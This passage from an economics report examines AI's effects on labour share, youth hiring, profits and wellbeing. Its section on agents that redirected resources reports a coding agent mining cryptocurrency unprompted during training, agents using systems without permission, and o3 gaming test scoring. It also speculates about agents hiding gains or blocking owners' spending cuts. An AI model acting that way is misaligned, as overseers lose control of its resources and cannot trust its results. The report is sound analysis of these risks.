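Most of the decline also came before generative AI. The labour share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). On those figures, roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the fall to 52.7% had already happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers at the New York Fed (2026) compared the drop after the pandemic with earlier periods and found that the labour share moved with the business cycle much as it had before. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon,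 thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI too. AI may still have contributed to the last one or two percentage points of the decline.

Household income after tax is a better guide to how people are doing than wages alone, because it also includes dividends and government transfers. It fell by 0.2% after inflation in September 2026 and rose by 0.5% in October, while consumption rose by 0.1% and then stayed flat, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Businesses did better in the third quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, after a rise of $384 billion in the second quarter, according to the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Consumption has not collapsed, but the latest monthly figures are weak for an economy growing that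 fast.

The pattern elsewhere is similar but less pronounced. The International Labour Organization found in 2024 that workers' share of world income fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and then levelled off. That pause coincided with the spread of generative AI. In Great Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that regular pay in the third quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% higher after inflation than a year earlier.

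### Employment in jobs exposed to AI

National totals could hide losses among the workers whose tasks AI does best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for such losses in records from ADP, a US payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

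Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no general loss of jobs. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. In July 2025 this gap was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap.

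The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose those jobs more often than before, and their base pay hardly diverged from that of other young workers, although the data exclude bonuses and company shares. Young workers did worst in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as a helper.

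This pattern fits AI replacing junior workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present it as proof that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and graduate hiring may have weakened for other reasons. In one analysis comparing the most and least exposed groups, the gap for young workers is 18%. It shrinks to 9% after adjusting for education, and to 8% after also adjusting for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. The margin of error around the 8% estimate runs from a 19% loss to a 3% gain.

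Adjusting for education could also remove part of a real effect, since AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which suggests that interest rates don't fully explain it.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern against public data. One comparison uses government records on private employers in 21 states, from a base period in 2021 and 2022 to the end of 2025.

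| Change in employment | Exposed industries | Other industries | Exposed relative to other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −13% | +9% | −20% |
| Ages 35–44 | +2% | +7% | −5% |

Employment in exposed industries weakened for both age groups, but young workers' employment there fell about 16% relative to older workers'. Meng and Chen applied the same method to downturns before generative AI existed and found equivalent falls of 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–09 recession. Young people in these industries seem to suffer whenever hiring is weak.

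The one difference in the recent episode is that employment of older workers in exposed industries appears to have grown slightly, whereas in both earlier downturns they lost jobs too. We would expect this if AI were replacing beginners and helping experienced staff, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small fall. A second comparison, based on a household survey, found a relative decline of about 12%, which shrank to 2% when Meng and Chen weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally.

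Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not should better isolate AI's effect, but these studies also disagree. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI and another that found increased hiring of entry-level software engineers at firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand (2026)* raises the related problem that the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to the state of the economy.

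The most reassuring evidence comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). Two years after ChatGPT's release, they ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2% in either direction. That was before AI agents could do long tasks reliably, so the result may not hold for current systems.

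Together, the studies show that beginners are probably finding it harder to get into jobs exposed to AI, but they don't establish how much of this AI caused. If AI is responsible, the shortage of experienced workers discussed earlier could follow.

### Who receives the income from AI

The overall rise in profits is a poor measure of what AI earns, because profits have also grown very fast in industries where AI can't be the main reason. According to *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026), the economy grew by 53.5% between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, profits in the industries that sell AI rose by 303% (computers and electronics) and 270% (information). Profits also rose by 292% in chemicals, which consists largely of drug companies, and by 590% in fossil fuels.

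Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported revenue of about $216 billion and profit of about $120 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026. Cloud companies are among the buyers. Amazon's operations brought in about $140 billion in cash in 2025, and the company spent about $128 billion of it on property and equipment. Google's parent company, Alphabet, brought in about $165 billion and spent about $91 billion. Not all of this spending was for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

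Amazon reported a profit of about $78 billion, although it had only $11 billion in cash left. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years a company uses it, so a company can report a large profit in the same year that it spends nearly all its cash on new equipment.

Part of what one company reinvests in data centres becomes another company's profit. Of every $100 that customers paid Nvidia, about $56 became profit for its shareholders. The other $44 covered staff, suppliers and taxes. Spending on data centres overstates the labour and materials that machines absorb, because part of the price is a rent that people collect.

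Most companies that develop AI models were still spending more than they earned. OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent about $6.7 billion on research and development alone, the technology publication The Information reported. Investors covered the shortfall, so users paid less than the full cost of what they used.

Users' gains don't appear in any of these accounts. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated them in 2025 by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Across 82 million users and 12 months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, many times what AI companies earned from generative AI in the country. Answers to hypothetical questions can be far off, and people who have never gone without a service may misjudge how much they would miss it. Even if the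 true figure were a quarter as large, users would have gained more from AI than its developers did.

The profits go to a fairly small group. According to the Federal Reserve, the wealthiest tenth of US households own nearly nine tenths of the stock held by households. Most people therefore gain from AI mainly as users and only a little as shareholders.

Heavy reinvestment and machine capture both put output into more machines instead of human consumption, but people can stop reinvestment. Under pressure from investors after the company's share price collapsed, Meta's managers cut capital spending from about $32 billion in 2022 to about $28 billion in 2023, and they began paying a dividend in 2024. Reinvestment would become capture if owners tried to cut spending in the same way and AI agents could prevent them or had already used up the money.

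Owners could also be wrong about the returns. If a company builds $100 billion worth of data centres and customers never want them, people lose $100 billion of possible consumption. This is ordinary waste from a bad investment, as it would be with unwanted railways or office blocks.

### Agents that kept or redirected resources

In trials where AI agents run businesses, the gains have so far gone to people rather than to the agents. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to customers who asked, and did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks worth $15. The customers captured the surplus and the shop lost money. A second phase with newer models and better tools largely stopped the losses, and the profits belonged to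 the owners.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey runs on social media, is the nearest thing to an AI with its own fortune. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and enthusiasts later sent it digital tokens that were at times worth more than $1 million. The donors gave openly, partly as a joke. Ayrey holds the assets as the AI's nominee and is still in charge.

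Diversion in the strict sense has also occurred. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team connected with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports that a coding agent used some of its graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to. The researchers found out because security systems flagged unusual activity. They say the mining raised costs and created legal risk, but they do not report that the agent built up any holdings.

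This is the closest known case to Pinter's model, because the agent diverted computing capacity from useful work. That doesn't show the agent was trying to make money, since training by trial and error makes a system try many actions, and mining may have been one of them.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents also used computer systems without permission.

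Gaming a test is a much more common form of diversion. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured it in OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. The model tried to cheat the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on one set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on a larger and more varied set. METR thinks the rate was higher on the first set partly because o3 could see how the scoring worked. This fits the coding experiment described earlier.

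Neither rate measures how much capacity agents divert in the economy, because METR's tasks are not a sample of commercial work and o3 is now an old model. Still, the rates suggest that Pinter's range of 1% to 6.5%, obtained by asking AI models, could be far too high or too low depending on how owners check the work.

None of these cases shows an AI accumulating resources over a long period. The cheating ended with each test, and people could switch off the agents that misused computing power. But an agent that hid its gains would not appear among these cases. The Alibaba team noticed the mining only because it set off alarms, and an agent that wasted the same processors on pointless calculations might never have set any off. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that agents sometimes divert resources than that no agent has kept them.

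### Job loss, income and life satisfaction

Income figures leave out much of what people lose when they lose their work. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) uses annual survey data on the same German men to compare each man's life satisfaction when he had a job and when he did not. This comparison matters because unhappy people may be more likely to become unemployed. Unemployment reduced life satisfaction by much more than the fall in income could explain.

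Transfers might not compensate for this, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that losing a job lowers life satisfaction by 1 point on a ten-point scale even if income stays the same, and that each doubling of income raises it by 0.3 points. Someone who lost their job would then need about ten times their old income to be as satisfied as before. Comparisons that hold current income constant may overstate the non-monetary loss, because people who lose a job often expect lower pay for years, which current income doesn't reflect.

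Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from breaking a social expectation. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had already stopped working. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were unemployed.

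So this part of the harm could shrink if most people stopped working. But retired people can look back on a career, and unemployed people in Clark's data could still hope to find a job. We know much less about how people would fare if they had never been needed at work.

Cash payments can improve wellbeing, though perhaps not for long. In a US trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller et al., 2024) found that the larger payment reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but these benefits had faded by the second. The trial took place in a society where most adults work, and the payments had a fixed end date, so a permanent income could have different effects.

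There is still little direct evidence on how AI affects wellbeing. Giuntella, König and Stella (*Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers*, 2025) followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 and compared people in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. They found no sizeable effect on life satisfaction or mental health. When they instead measured exposure by workers' own reports of how much they dealt with AI, they found small declines in life and job satisfaction. AI may not have caused these declines, since people who dislike their jobs may notice it more.

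The data end two years before ChatGPT, so they are limited evidence about current systems. A study of workers also misses people who never get hired. If AI's main effect is that firms hire fewer 23-year-olds, as the payroll data suggest, the people who lose most would not appear among the exposed workers. To include them, researchers would have to follow young people from before they finish their education.

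### What national accounts cannot detect

National accounts record payments between people, firms and governments, but diversion need not involve any payment. Suppose that AI agents waste 5% of a data centre that costs $1 billion a year to run. The firm records $1 billion in costs whether or not this happens. The $50 million worth of wasted computing reduces what the firm produces, but statisticians have no way to count output that was never produced. If diversion rose slowly from 1% to 5% across the economy, it would look like slightly disappointing productivity growth.

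The accounts also classify a purchase by what it is and who legally makes it. A data centre counts as business investment whether it is used to serve customers, compete for market share or run agents that pursue their own goals. A company whose human director follows an agent's instructions counts as human-owned. If such companies became more common, the official human share would stay the same even as people lost control of the income it counts.

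Economic accounts may understate how much AI has helped people, because a free AI service adds little to measured consumption even if people would pay a lot to keep it. When a person loses a job and a transfer replaces the wage, the accounts don't record the loss of the status and daily routine that came with the job.
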